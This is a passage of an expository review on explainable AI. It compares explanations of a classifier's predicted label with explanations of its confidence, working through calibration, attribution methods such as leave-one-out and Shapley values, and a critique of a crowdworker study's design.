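# Whether Users Prefer Explanations of Model Confidence or of Predicted Labels

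## What a label explanation and a confidence explanation each tell the user

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews or true and false for claims. For each input it returns a label, which is the class it picks, and usually a number called its confidence, which indicates how sure it is. A label explanation is an account of why the model picked that label; fact-checking studies call it a verdict explanation. A confidence explanation is an account of why the model is as sure or unsure as it is, and several papers call it an uncertainty explanation. Most research on explainable AI has dealt with labels. Schiller and Chiaburu (2026) point out in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* that methods for tracing a model's uncertainty back to features of its input are more recent. Only a few experiments have compared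 the two kinds of explanation to find out which people prefer and which helps them more.

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (Chen, Du and Ji, 2022) opens with a film review that a language model has to classify as POSITIVE or NEGATIVE. The model correctly answers POSITIVE, with 69% confidence. A label explanation would usually highlight the two words that contribute most to that answer, but those words don't explain why the confidence is only 69%. Removing two other words, "dreadful" and "hard", raises the confidence to 93% and leaves the answer unchanged.

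The label explanation attributes the POSITIVE prediction to the review's favourable words. The confidence explanation shows that confidence is no higher than 69% because "dreadful" and "hard" count against that label. With only the label explanation, a user may find the prediction reasonable but not know why the model wasn't more confident. Seeing "hard" flagged as well lets the user go back to the review and check what the reviewer found hard.

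### When a confidence figure tracks accuracy

The model gives each class a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into class probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest probability, and Chen and colleagues take that probability as the confidence. With two classes, if the probability of POSITIVE is 69%, the probability of NEGATIVE is 31%.

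Nothing in the softmax guarantees that answers at 69% are right 69% of the time. Calibration is the name for that agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

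where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. This is a property of many predictions taken together. A single review at 69% is simply right or wrong, and cannot show that the figure was too high.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were mostly overconfident. They suspect the training objective but don't claim that it is the cause. The training penalty falls as a network assigns a higher probability to the correct class, so a network that already gets nearly every training example right can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites a later comparison in which two newer image architectures combined high accuracy with good calibration, so large networks are not always overconfident.

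The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $M$ is the number of bins. Suppose a model classifies 200 reviews and its confidences fall into three bins.

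| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Weighted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 40 | 65% | 24 | 60% | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| 80–90% | 60 | 85% | 45 | 75% | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 90–100% | 100 | 97% | 91 | 91% | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |

The expected calibration error is 7 percentage points, within the range of 4 to 10 that Guo and colleagues typically found before any correction. A low error doesn't prove that the confidence is useful. A model that showed 80% confidence on every review and got 80% of them right would have an error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help users pick out the wrong answers.

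Temperature scaling is a simple repair. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The $z_k$ are the logits and $\hat{q}$ is the corrected confidence. A temperature $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them out. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. The engineer picks $T$ using held-out examples.

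Chen and colleagues applied temperature scaling to BERT and RoBERTa, two pre-trained language models, on three tasks. For BERT on film reviews, the best temperature was 4.59, and the calibration error fell from 8.45% to 2.85%. The correction worked less well on tweets by US senators, where RoBERTa's error fell from 8.45% to 4.29%. These results may also overstate how well the method works, since *VOLTA* reports that a 2019 evaluation found temperature scaling less well calibrated than earlier work had claimed.

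A temperature that high greatly changes the confidence an explanation has to account for. If a two-class prediction has a confidence of 69% after scaling with $T = 4.59$, the gap between its scaled logits is ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.80. The raw gap was 4.59 times as large, about 3.67, which corresponds to a confidence of 97.5%. By the same arithmetic, a scaled confidence of 93% was more than 99.99% before scaling. Deleting the two words would therefore have raised the raw confidence by only about 2.5 percentage points, and a user would have seen little that needed explaining.

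Scaling does not change whether deleting a word raises or lowers a two-class model's confidence, so "dreadful" and "hard" would count against POSITIVE with or without it. Calibration links the size of the confidence figure to the risk of error. Suppose a model's answers at 69% confidence were right 95% of the time. An explanation of what lowered the figure to 69% could describe the model's arithmetic correctly and still mislead a user deciding whether to double-check the answer, because the figure does not reflect accuracy.

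There is more reason to doubt the 93% than the 69%, because Chen and colleagues report calibration on intact test examples and the 93% is for a review with words missing. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, show that models often give unreliable probabilities on inputs that an explanation method has altered, and prove that this harms the explanation. Their experiments used image models, so it is unclear how large the problem is for deleted words. It seems safer to treat the jump to 93% as evidence that removing the words raises the model's confidence than as an accurate measure of a 24-point increase.

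### Three numbers that go by the name of confidence

The user studies do not all compute confidence in the same way. Chen and colleagues use the class probability. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, use the margin, which is the largest class probability minus the second largest. For two classes this reduces to |2*p* − 1|, as *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) spells out. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, start from entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the classes:

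$$u = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, so it measures uncertainty. A common way to convert it into a measure of certainty is to divide it by its maximum and subtract the result from 1. The three definitions give very different figures for the film review.

| | Class probability | Margin | Entropy (natural log) | Certainty from entropy |
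|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 69% | 38% | 0.62 | 11% |
| Without "dreadful" and "hard" | 93% | 86% | 0.25 | 63% |

The predictions are the same in each column, but a user who saw 11% would presumably treat the answer quite differently from one who saw 69%. Only the class probability can be compared directly with accuracy. For example, in a calibrated two-class model, a margin of 38% corresponds to 69% accuracy.

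Le and colleagues give the example of a person whom the model expects to earn less than $50,000, with a confidence of 57.8%. Changing the person's occupation lowers the confidence to 42.1% or 30.1%, but the predicted label stays the same. The two lower figures can't be the predicted label's probability in a two-class model, because the other label would win at anything under 50%. All three figures make sense as margins between the two class probabilities, and correspond to probabilities of about 79%, 71% and 65% for the predicted label. Somewhat confusingly, Le and colleagues introduce the confidence score as the chance that the prediction is correct, although a margin doesn't measure that chance.

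Warren and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model labels a claim about windmills "False" with 31% certainty. The model chooses among three labels (true, false, and not enough information), so the most probable label must have a probability of at least one third, and 31% must be some other measure. Under the conversion from entropy above, probabilities of 73%, 17% and 10% would produce it. A user who read 31% as the chance that "False" was right would conclude that the model was probably wrong, even though "False" might have a much higher probability than either of the other labels.

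With two classes, the three definitions rank any two predictions in the same order of confidence, but with three classes they can rank them differently. For example, one prediction may have probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and another 60%, 20% and 20%. The class probability is equal, but the second prediction is surer by margin (40 points against 20), and the first is surer by entropy (0.67 against 0.95, where lower is surer). An explanation of confidence therefore depends on which definition it uses. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point about Shapley values, a family of methods that divide a model's output among its input features, where the quantity the researcher chooses to divide determines which aspect of the uncertainty the explanation covers.

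Measures of confidence can also disagree when a change to the input flips the label. Chen and colleagues track the probability of the original label, so if a deletion turned POSITIVE into NEGATIVE at 80%, their figure would drop from 69% to 20%. The margin is measured from whichever class is leading, so it would rise from 38% to 60%. Le and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only changes that keep the label the same.

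### When the two explanations share a source

How much a confidence explanation differs from a label explanation depends on how the researchers produce it. Chen and colleagues take both from a single ranking of words. They rank each word by its attribution score, which measures how much the word raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. The top-ranked words, called *important words*, explain the label. The words at the bottom, which have negative scores, are called *uncertain words* and explain the model's uncertainty.

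With two classes, the link is even closer. Any probability that "dreadful" takes from POSITIVE goes to NEGATIVE, so the words that lower the model's confidence are also the words that best support the label it did not predict. This makes a confidence explanation of this sort easy to understand as the evidence for the other label. But low confidence can come from conflicting evidence or from a lack of evidence, and a list of opposing words explains the first much better. For example, a model could well be about 55% confident in its label for a review that reads, in full, "Saw it on Tuesday with my brother," without any single word strongly favoring either label. The ranking would then be of little use.

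The two explanations can point to different features when the confidence is computed separately from the label. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) derives uncertainty from reconstruction error, which measures how poorly a model rebuilds each feature of a patient's data. In the simpler of its two versions, the explanation consists of the errors on the individual features. A blood value that is unusual for the patient could then account for most of the uncertainty without influencing the diagnosis. The other version multiplies each error by that feature's importance for the prediction, so the confidence explanation partly reflects what influenced the label.

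A prose explanation of a model's uncertainty can also fail to match the uncertainty that was computed. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, present a method called CLUE (here "Sun's CLUE", because Antorán has an unrelated method with the same name). It takes a claim and two pieces of evidence and first computes the entropy over the possible verdicts. It then picks out pairs of passages that agree or conflict, and prompts the language model to write an explanation that refers to them. Nothing in this procedure forces the text to match the entropy. Sun and colleagues tested the match by inserting random words into the input and checking whether the explanations mentioned the ones that changed the entropy most. In their main experiments the correlation never rose much above 0.10, which is weak but better than plain prompting, where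 it was negative.

Warren and colleagues used Sun's CLUE for their confidence explanations. For the claim that a windmill may never generate the energy that went into building it, the reader learns from the label explanation that the claim rests on a distorted quotation and that a well-placed windmill can repay its energy in three years or less. The confidence explanation describes three pairs of passages, one that raised the model's certainty and two that lowered it. It therefore includes reasons for confidence as well as doubt, unlike a list of uncertain words. It also overlaps with the label explanation, since both draw on contradictions between the claim and the first piece of evidence.

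### What the studies measure

Studies of these explanations use four kinds of measure. Prediction-task accuracy is how often a person correctly predicts what the model will do, such as which label it will give or whether deleting the highlighted words would raise its confidence. Stated preference is what people say they want or find helpful, by vote, ranking or rating. Trust ratings measure how much people agree with statements about the system, such as that it is competent or that they would feel comfortable acting on its information. Reliance is what people do with the model's answer. Warren and colleagues, for example, let participants either use the model's prediction or do more research, and accepting a wrong prediction counts as overreliance.

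## How the words that lower a model's confidence are found

Chen and colleagues ranked words using two existing methods for explaining labels. Both methods delete words, run the model again and record how much the probability of the predicted label changes.

### Leave-one-out

The simpler method, leave-one-out, deletes a single word at a time. The model first classifies the whole text $x$ and returns a label $\hat{y}$ with probability $f_{\hat{y}}(x)$. The researcher then deletes word $i$, runs the model on what remains, and subtracts:

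$$S_i = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x_{\setminus i})$$

The method then puts the word back and removes the next one. A word that supported the label gets a positive score, and one that lowered the model's confidence gets a negative score. The film reviews average 231 words, so explaining one of average length takes 232 runs of the model.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored words in much the same way to find out why sentiment models made errors. They measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, which requires labelled text. Chen and colleagues use the model's predicted label, so their version also works on unlabelled text. However, when the prediction is wrong, a word that lowers confidence may be evidence for the correct label.

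A negative score can also mean that the model has misread a word. The most negative scores listed by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky include one for "bonehead" in the strongly positive phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" and one for "lacks" in a review that goes on to praise the film's intelligence. Neither word is a real argument against the film. A user who sees "bonehead" flagged learns something useful about the model only after rereading the sentence to see how the reviewer used the word.

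### Sampling Shapley

Deleting one word at a time fails when words duplicate each other. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1 if either value does. Hiding either value alone leaves the result unchanged, so both get a score of zero even though together they determine the result. A film review containing both "dreadful" and "awful" could cause the same problem, because either word alone may be enough to keep the model's confidence low.

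Their remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. It measures the word's effect in the presence of every possible subset of the other words and takes a weighted average:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f_{\hat{y}}(S \cup \{i\}) - f_{\hat{y}}(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $S$ is a subset that leaves out word $i$. A 231-word review has $2^{230}$ such subsets for each word, far too many to try, so Sampling Shapley draws some at random. Štrumbelj and Kononenko put the features in a random order, take those that come before feature $i$, and compare the model's output with and without $i$. They replace the features they ignore with random values, whereas Chen and colleagues leave the words out and average over $M = 200$ subsets:

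$$S_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl[f_{\hat{y}}\bigl(x^{(m)}_{\setminus i} \cup \{x_i\}\bigr) - f_{\hat{y}}\bigl(x^{(m)}_{\setminus i}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

If computed literally, this takes 400 runs of the model per word, or about 92,000 for an average review. Even so, 200 samples per word is not many, since Štrumbelj and Kononenko needed about 1,000 per feature for a reasonably low error, even on small synthetic datasets with only a few features.

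### One sentence scored both ways

Suppose a model labels the three-word review "Not bad, funny" POSITIVE with 80% confidence. The table gives invented probabilities of POSITIVE for every version of the review, arranged to show the effect of "bad". The weights come from the Shapley formula for three words.

| Other words present | Without "bad" | With "bad" | Effect of "bad" (points) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
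| none | 50% | 5% | −45 | 1/3 |
| not | 40% | 60% | +20 | 1/6 |
| funny | 95% | 50% | −45 | 1/6 |
| not, funny | 40% | 80% | +40 | 1/3 |

Leave-one-out uses only the last row. Deleting "bad" leaves "Not funny" and lowers the probability of POSITIVE to 40%, so "bad" scores +40. The Shapley value for "bad" is the weighted average of all four rows, −5.8. The other two words get their scores the same way.

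| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| not | +30 | +6.7 |
| bad | +40 | −5.8 |
| funny | +20 | +29.2 |

Leave-one-out therefore finds no uncertain words and ranks "bad" as the strongest support for POSITIVE. The Shapley value identifies "bad" as the only uncertain word and "funny" as the main reason for the label, which most readers would probably find more sensible. The Shapley scores also add up to 30 points, the difference between the 80% for the full review and the 50% for an empty one. The leave-one-out scores add up to 90, a total with no particular meaning.

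But a user who learns from Shapley values that "bad" lowers confidence, and deletes the word to check, will see the probability fall from 80% to 40% and the label flip to NEGATIVE. Only leave-one-out scores directly measure the effect of removing one word. This difference matters for the experiment in which people judged whether removing the highlighted words would raise confidence.

With 200 random orderings, sampling gives the score for "bad" a standard error of about 2.8 points, so roughly one run in fifty would give "bad" a positive score and miss the only uncertain word.

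### Removing the words and measuring again

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on BERT and RoBERTa. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, Wikipedia comments as toxic or nontoxic, and tweets by US senators as Democratic or Republican. For each dataset, the researchers drew 1,000 test examples at random and removed the lowest-scoring words all at once, 10 from each review and 5 from each comment or tweet. They then compared the models' average confidence before and after the removal, grouping the examples by their original confidence.

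Confidence rose with both methods, but overall it rose more with Sampling Shapley. The averages appear only in a chart, but six printed examples show roughly how large the change was. In these, the researchers removed only two words.

| Text | Model | Method | Predicted label | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review | BERT | Leave-one-out | NEGATIVE | 69% | 80% |
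| Film review | RoBERTa | Sampling Shapley | POSITIVE | 51% | 86% |
| Comment | BERT | Leave-one-out | NONTOXIC | 83% | 97% |
| Comment | RoBERTa | Sampling Shapley | NONTOXIC | 71% | 94% |
| Tweet | BERT | Sampling Shapley | DEMOCRATIC | 64% | 95% |
| Tweet | RoBERTa | Leave-one-out | REPUBLICAN | 85% | 94% |

The larger gains all come from Sampling Shapley, but these are chosen examples on different texts, so they are weak evidence of the typical gap between the methods. A gain in confidence also isn't always an improvement. The second comment opens with an obscene insult to another Wikipedia editor, and many readers would call it toxic, but deleting two words made RoBERTa much more confident that it was not toxic.

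The test is partly circular, because leave-one-out gives a word a negative score only if deleting it raises the model's confidence. Deleting one such word is therefore guaranteed to raise it. The test also shows that confidence still rises when several of these words are deleted together. Sampling Shapley may have done better because it scores each word in many versions of the text that already have other words missing. The chart has no comparison with deleting the same number of random words, which would have shown how much of the rise depends on which words are deleted. That comparison would matter most for the tweets, which average 34 words and so lose about 15% of their length, against 4% for a film review.

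### Which words turned out to be uncertain

To see which words came up repeatedly, Chen and colleagues collected the five most important and five most uncertain words from each explanation and measured how strongly each word $e$ went with each predicted label $y$:

$$\text{LMI}(e, y) = p(e, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid e)}{p(y)}$$

This measure, local mutual information, is high for words that appear often in explanations of a label and more often there than chance would predict. When Sampling Shapley was used to score words for RoBERTa on film reviews, "great" was an important word for POSITIVE and an uncertain word for NEGATIVE, while "bad" was the reverse. One would expect this symmetry with only two labels.

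Chen and colleagues also report that negations such as "not" and "no" were prominent among the uncertain words but missing from the important ones. They infer that models may not use negations to choose a label, even though these words lower their confidence. Their longer lists don't fully support this. "No" and "nothing" are both among RoBERTa's ten most typical important words for NEGATIVE, and BERT's list for the same label has "not" among both the important and the uncertain words. That would make sense if "not" supports NEGATIVE in "not good" and opposes it in "not bad", but a user can't tell from a list of highlighted words which effect it had.

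The leave-one-out lists are less informative. BERT's top uncertain words for POSITIVE reviews are "i", "movie", "this", "was" and "to". This is partly because the measure favours common words, but the Shapley list for the same model still includes "bad", "nothing" and "no". Deleting one word from a review of over 200 words probably changes the confidence very little, so the bottom of a leave-one-out ranking may be mostly noise.

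### Where deletion breaks down

In the invented review, deleting "not" lowers the confidence from 80% to 50%, and deleting "bad" lowers it to 40%. Deleting both leaves "funny" and raises it to 95%, which a user would not expect from a list of single-word scores. Scores also change as words are deleted. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question about a company that won a free advertisement. "Advertisement" was the most important word in the question after one deletion and the least important after the next.

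A second problem is that the shortened text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Feng and colleagues studied this with input reduction, which deletes the word with the lowest importance score, recalculates the scores, and repeats for as long as the model's answer stays the same. In one example, the procedure cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", asked about a paragraph on Tesla, down to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

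The procedure often cut examples to one or two words with little or no loss of the model's confidence on reading comprehension, logical inference between sentences, and questions about images. Feng and colleagues gave crowdworkers the original and reduced versions of 200 examples per task. On reading comprehension, the workers' score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and on the image questions their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. On inference, their accuracy fell most for pairs where the first sentence implied the second and hardly at all for neutral pairs. When workers chose between a reduced example and one with words deleted at random, they chose each about equally often.

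Input reduction first deletes the words with the lowest scores, which Chen and colleagues call uncertain words. Their removal test is therefore the same as the first steps of input reduction, except that they don't recalculate the scores between deletions. A rise in confidence is weak evidence that the deleted words counted against the label, because confidence can also rise when the deleted words were needed to make sense of the text. Chen and colleagues distinguish their work from Feng's by saying that his reduced inputs no longer contain the information needed for a prediction. Removing 10 words out of 231 is indeed much milder than cutting a question to one word, so the distinction is fair for most film reviews, but it is less so for a text as short as a tweet.

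Feng and colleagues point out that temperature scaling, a calibration method, adjusts confidence across the whole set of predictions and does not correct overconfidence on particular odd inputs. Retraining the models to be unsure about reduced inputs helped more. The average reading-comprehension question then kept about five words after reduction instead of two, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall. The question about Tesla was reduced to "spend Astor money on?", at 52% confidence, and crowdworkers' scores on the reduced questions rose from 32 to 52.

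Feng's models predate BERT, but he and his colleagues got similar results on film-review sentiment, so the worry applies to one of Chen's tasks. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) uses input reduction to interpret BERT sentiment models and repeats the condition that the model must give meaningful confidence values for input it hasn't seen.

### Replacing words or changing the model's internal representation

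Replacing a word keeps the sentence whole, but what the test measures depends on the replacement. If "awful" replaces "dreadful", the criticism remains, so the model's confidence should barely change. A large change would suggest that the model was reacting to the particular word rather than its meaning. Using a neutral word, or the blank token that BERT-style models learn to fill in, comes closer to testing how the model would behave without the criticism. Chen and colleagues mention synonyms as an alternative to deletion but leave them to future work, because swapping words can produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in ways that cause a model to make mistakes.

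A model's own predictions can help judge which replacements are natural. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the attribution score of each token (a word or piece of a word) with the range of other tokens that the model predicts as plausible in the same place, for seven prompts and eight models. A deletion test doesn't check whether the altered text is plausible.

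Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *CUE*, avoid editing the text at all. CUE, which is unrelated to either method called CLUE, perturbs the list of numbers by which the language model represents the text internally:

1. The researchers train a classifier as usual and then freeze it.
2. They insert a second network that compresses the internal representation, adds random noise and rebuilds it. Its training keeps the rebuilt version and its prediction close to the originals while raising the entropy of the prediction.
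3. They compare the original with the rebuilt version, find which parts of the compressed code account for most of the difference, and trace those parts back to tokens in the text.

CUE reduced the original classifier's calibration error in all 16 combinations of four language models and four datasets, and did better than all three alternative corrections in 12 of them. For example, BERT's calibration error on judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 10.0% to 6.8%. However, better calibration doesn't show that CUE has picked out the right words.

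For the words themselves, Li, Sun and colleagues rely on individual cases. In one, a commenter complains that a forum's moderators have "itchy trigger fingers", and the model predicts disappointment when the correct label is disapproval. CUE flagged the idiom. Masking it reduced the model's uncertainty and changed the predicted label, and rewording it more plainly also made the model more confident. This is encouraging, but the researchers went back to replacing words in the text to check CUE's answer.

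### Word-level methods for newer models

The results above come from an earlier generation of classifiers. BERT and RoBERTa, with roughly 110 and 125 million parameters in the versions used here, are small by current standards. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several new difficulties in applying the same methods to a large language model that writes its answers. The output is a sequence of words, so the researcher has to decide which number to explain. The input may include instructions and retrieved documents as well as the user's words, so the researcher also has to decide what counts as a feature. And running a very large model thousands of times for one explanation takes a lot of computation.

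The closest successor to Chen's approach is probably ShaQ, which Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, present as a way to find the phrases that make a question ambiguous. It clarifies phrases instead of deleting them. One language model picks out the ambiguous phrases, a second writes possible clarifications of each, a third answers the question under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups the answers by meaning. The value of clarifying a set of phrases $A$ is the expected fall in the entropy of the answers $Y$:

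$$v(A) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, c_A)\bigr]$$

Here $c_A$ denotes the clarifications of those phrases. ShaQ then divides the total among the phrases by Shapley values. Lee and colleagues explain why leave-one-out would not work with the example of a man in a suit who walks into a bank. Once a clarification establishes that he is a robber, the bank is unlikely to be a riverbank, so also clarifying "bank" adds little. If either clarification alone settled the answer, leave-one-out would give both phrases zero, just as removing either 1 from "1 OR 1" leaves the result unchanged, while the Shapley value would give each phrase half.

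Every version of the text that ShaQ tests is a complete question with extra information, so nonsensical fragments are much less of a concern. But ShaQ covers only uncertainty caused by ambiguity. "Dreadful" and "hard" may be clear in a mixed review and still lower the model's confidence, and ShaQ would have nothing to clarify. Its results also depend on the first language model finding the right phrases.

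Other recent methods analyze the words a model writes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) shades each word of an answer by the probability the model assigned it, with less probable words darker. The shading shows users where the model might easily have written a different word, but not what in the question lowered the model's confidence.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) read four kinds of uncertainty from a model's internal states as it reasons: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. They define a direction for each kind from the difference between words that express uncertainty and words that express certainty, and measure how closely the model's state at each token aligns with it. This could distinguish a review with mixed evidence from one with hardly any evidence, which a list of uncertain words does poorly. Braun and colleagues also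 found that pushing the model's internal state along these directions made it hesitate even on simple questions, so the directions appear to influence its behaviour. The method tracks doubt in the model's reasoning, but doesn't identify which words in the user's text caused it.

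## Can people tell whether removing words would raise confidence?

Highlighting uncertain words is only useful if people can tell from them what is holding the model's confidence down. Chen and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They took 30 random test examples for each combination of dataset and model, and generated explanations with two or three important words and two or three uncertain words. Five workers assessed each explanation, at $0.30 a time, which produced 900 annotations. Each worker answered five questions:

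1. Going by the text and the highlighted important words, which label did the model predict?
2. Given the model's label, how much sense do those words make, on a scale of 1 to 5?
3. Given the text and the model's probability, could removing the highlighted uncertain words increase that probability further?
4. How much could removing them change the probability, on a scale of 1 to 3?
5. Which type of explanation gives a better understanding of the prediction?

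The first and third questions are prediction tasks with right and wrong answers. The others ask for opinions. One of these is the vote in which 71% wanted confidence explanations in addition to label explanations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the two prediction tasks.

| Texts | Model | Label, leave-one-out | Confidence, leave-one-out | Label, Sampling Shapley | Confidence, Sampling Shapley |
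|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 63.33 | 86.67 | 67.50 | 87.50 |
| Comments | BERT | 60.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 90.00 |
| Tweets | BERT | 66.67 | 83.33 | 82.50 | 75.00 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 66.67 | 83.33 | 80.00 | 86.67 |
| Comments | RoBERTa | 80.00 | 83.33 | 80.00 | 86.67 |
| Tweets | RoBERTa | 63.33 | 60.00 | 75.00 | 65.00 |

Workers did better on the confidence question than on the label question in nine of the twelve comparisons. If every comparison counts equally, they averaged 81.2% on confidence and 72.6% on labels. All three exceptions were on political tweets, where workers averaged 70.8% on confidence and 71.9% on labels. On film reviews, they scored almost 17 points higher on confidence.

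Chen and colleagues conclude that people understand confidence explanations better than label explanations. They also report that workers marked 72.6% of the confidence explanations as identifying words that largely limit the model's confidence. (It is a coincidence that this matches the average score on labels.)

### What always answering "yes" would score

The problem with this conclusion is that the researchers highlighted the uncertain words because removing them tends to raise confidence. "Yes" is therefore nearly always the right answer to the third question, and a worker who always said yes without reading the texts would do very well. The researchers could have detected this with control items, which are texts where removing the highlighted words lowers the confidence or leaves it unchanged, so that the right answer is "no". Neither the 2022 paper nor its 2023 workshop version mentions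 such items or gives the share of texts for which "yes" was right.

Let $b$ be that share. Let $h$ be how often workers say yes when removal does raise confidence, and $f$ how often they say yes when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = b\,h + (1-b)(1-f)$$

Workers who understand the explanation say yes more often when yes is the right answer than when it is wrong, so $h$ is larger than $f$. But if $b$ is close to 1, the second term is close to 0, and accuracy is close to the rate at which workers say yes. Suppose yes is the right answer for 95 texts out of 100. A group that says yes 85% of the time, regardless of the words, would be right on about 81.5% of the texts. That is slightly more than a group that judges 81% of the texts correctly both when the answer is yes and when it is no.

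| Texts in the test | Group that says yes 85% of the time | Group that judges 81% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 95 with "yes" right, 5 with "no" | 81.5% | 81% |
| 50 with "yes" right, 50 with "no" | 50% | 81% |

On the first test, the group with no understanding does slightly better. Both groups score close to the real workers' average of 81.2%, and always answering yes would have scored 95%.

*Explaining Prediction Uncertainty of Pre-trained Language Models by Detecting Uncertain Words* (Chen and Ji, 2022), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, gives some idea of how often "yes" was the right answer. Chen and Ji deleted uncertain words one at a time from texts that a model had classified correctly but with less than 80% confidence. On film reviews, BERT's confidence peaked after about 20 deletions on average, and RoBERTa's after about 90 or more. Deleting two or three of these words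 should therefore raise a model's confidence on most film reviews.

The effect of removing words is harder to predict for short texts. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa's confidence peaked after an average of one deletion with leave-one-out and three with Sampling Shapley. Removing three words from a tweet could easily go past the peak, so "no" may have been the correct answer more often for tweets. That alone could explain why workers scored lower on them.

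Control items would have been easy to make from the important words in the same texts, since removing those words should usually lower the confidence. *Double Trouble* (2021) has an example of another kind of item, in which removing a word makes no difference. A model calls the sentence "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" positive with a confidence of 1.0, and the confidence stays at 1.0 whichever single word is removed. If workers had seen a mixture of such items without knowing which was which, their answers would have shown whether they could tell them apart.

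### Signs that workers were, and weren't, just saying yes

Comparing attribution methods gives a partial check on whether workers read the uncertain words closely. Switching from leave-one-out to Sampling Shapley raised the average score on labels from 66.7% to 78.6%, but the average on confidence only from 80.6% to 81.8%. If workers were reading the uncertain words closely, the average on confidence would probably have risen more. For BERT's positive film reviews, the leave-one-out list of typical uncertain words was mostly filler such as "movie", while the Shapley list included "bad", which is much easier to recognise as a word that lowers confidence. Yet workers scored 86.67% on BERT's film reviews with leave-one-out and 87.50% with Shapley.

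This would happen if workers tended to say yes regardless of the words, but it doesn't prove that they did. The lists pool words from many reviews, and the two or three words in any one review may have been more revealing than the lists. Workers could also have understood both sets of words equally well.

The scores on tweets are some evidence that workers weren't agreeing automatically. With RoBERTa, workers got only 60% and 65% right. If "yes" was the right answer for nearly all of those tweets, workers must have answered "no" more than a third of the time. They may well have been reading the words, because the typical uncertain words for tweets labelled Republican were "and", "this", "that" and "to". A sensible person could decide that deleting those words wouldn't matter, and be marked wrong.

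*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) gives further evidence that people don't automatically say yes. The study's classifiers had learned from Amazon reviews that the word "problems" predicts a positive review, because customers write things like "no more problems". In the study, 300 people judged whether each of four such words signalled positive or negative sentiment, and then whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the second question was always yes, but the participants didn't know that. The 50 people who had no aids judged the sentiment correctly about half the time, and said yes after only half of those correct judgements.

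However, Qu and colleagues deliberately chose words that look like evidence for the wrong sentiment. "Dreadful" in a review labelled POSITIVE is an obvious candidate for lowering confidence, so Chen's workers were probably more inclined to say yes. Qu and colleagues also scored answers differently. They state that the correct answer was always yes, and they gave credit for it only if the person had also picked the right sentiment. Half the words were positive and half negative, so someone who guessed the sentiment and always said yes would get about 50%, not 100%.

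The wording of Chen's questions may also have encouraged workers to answer yes. The third question is whether removing the words "can further increase" the probability, and the fourth is how much the probability could change.

### How much confidence was there to gain?

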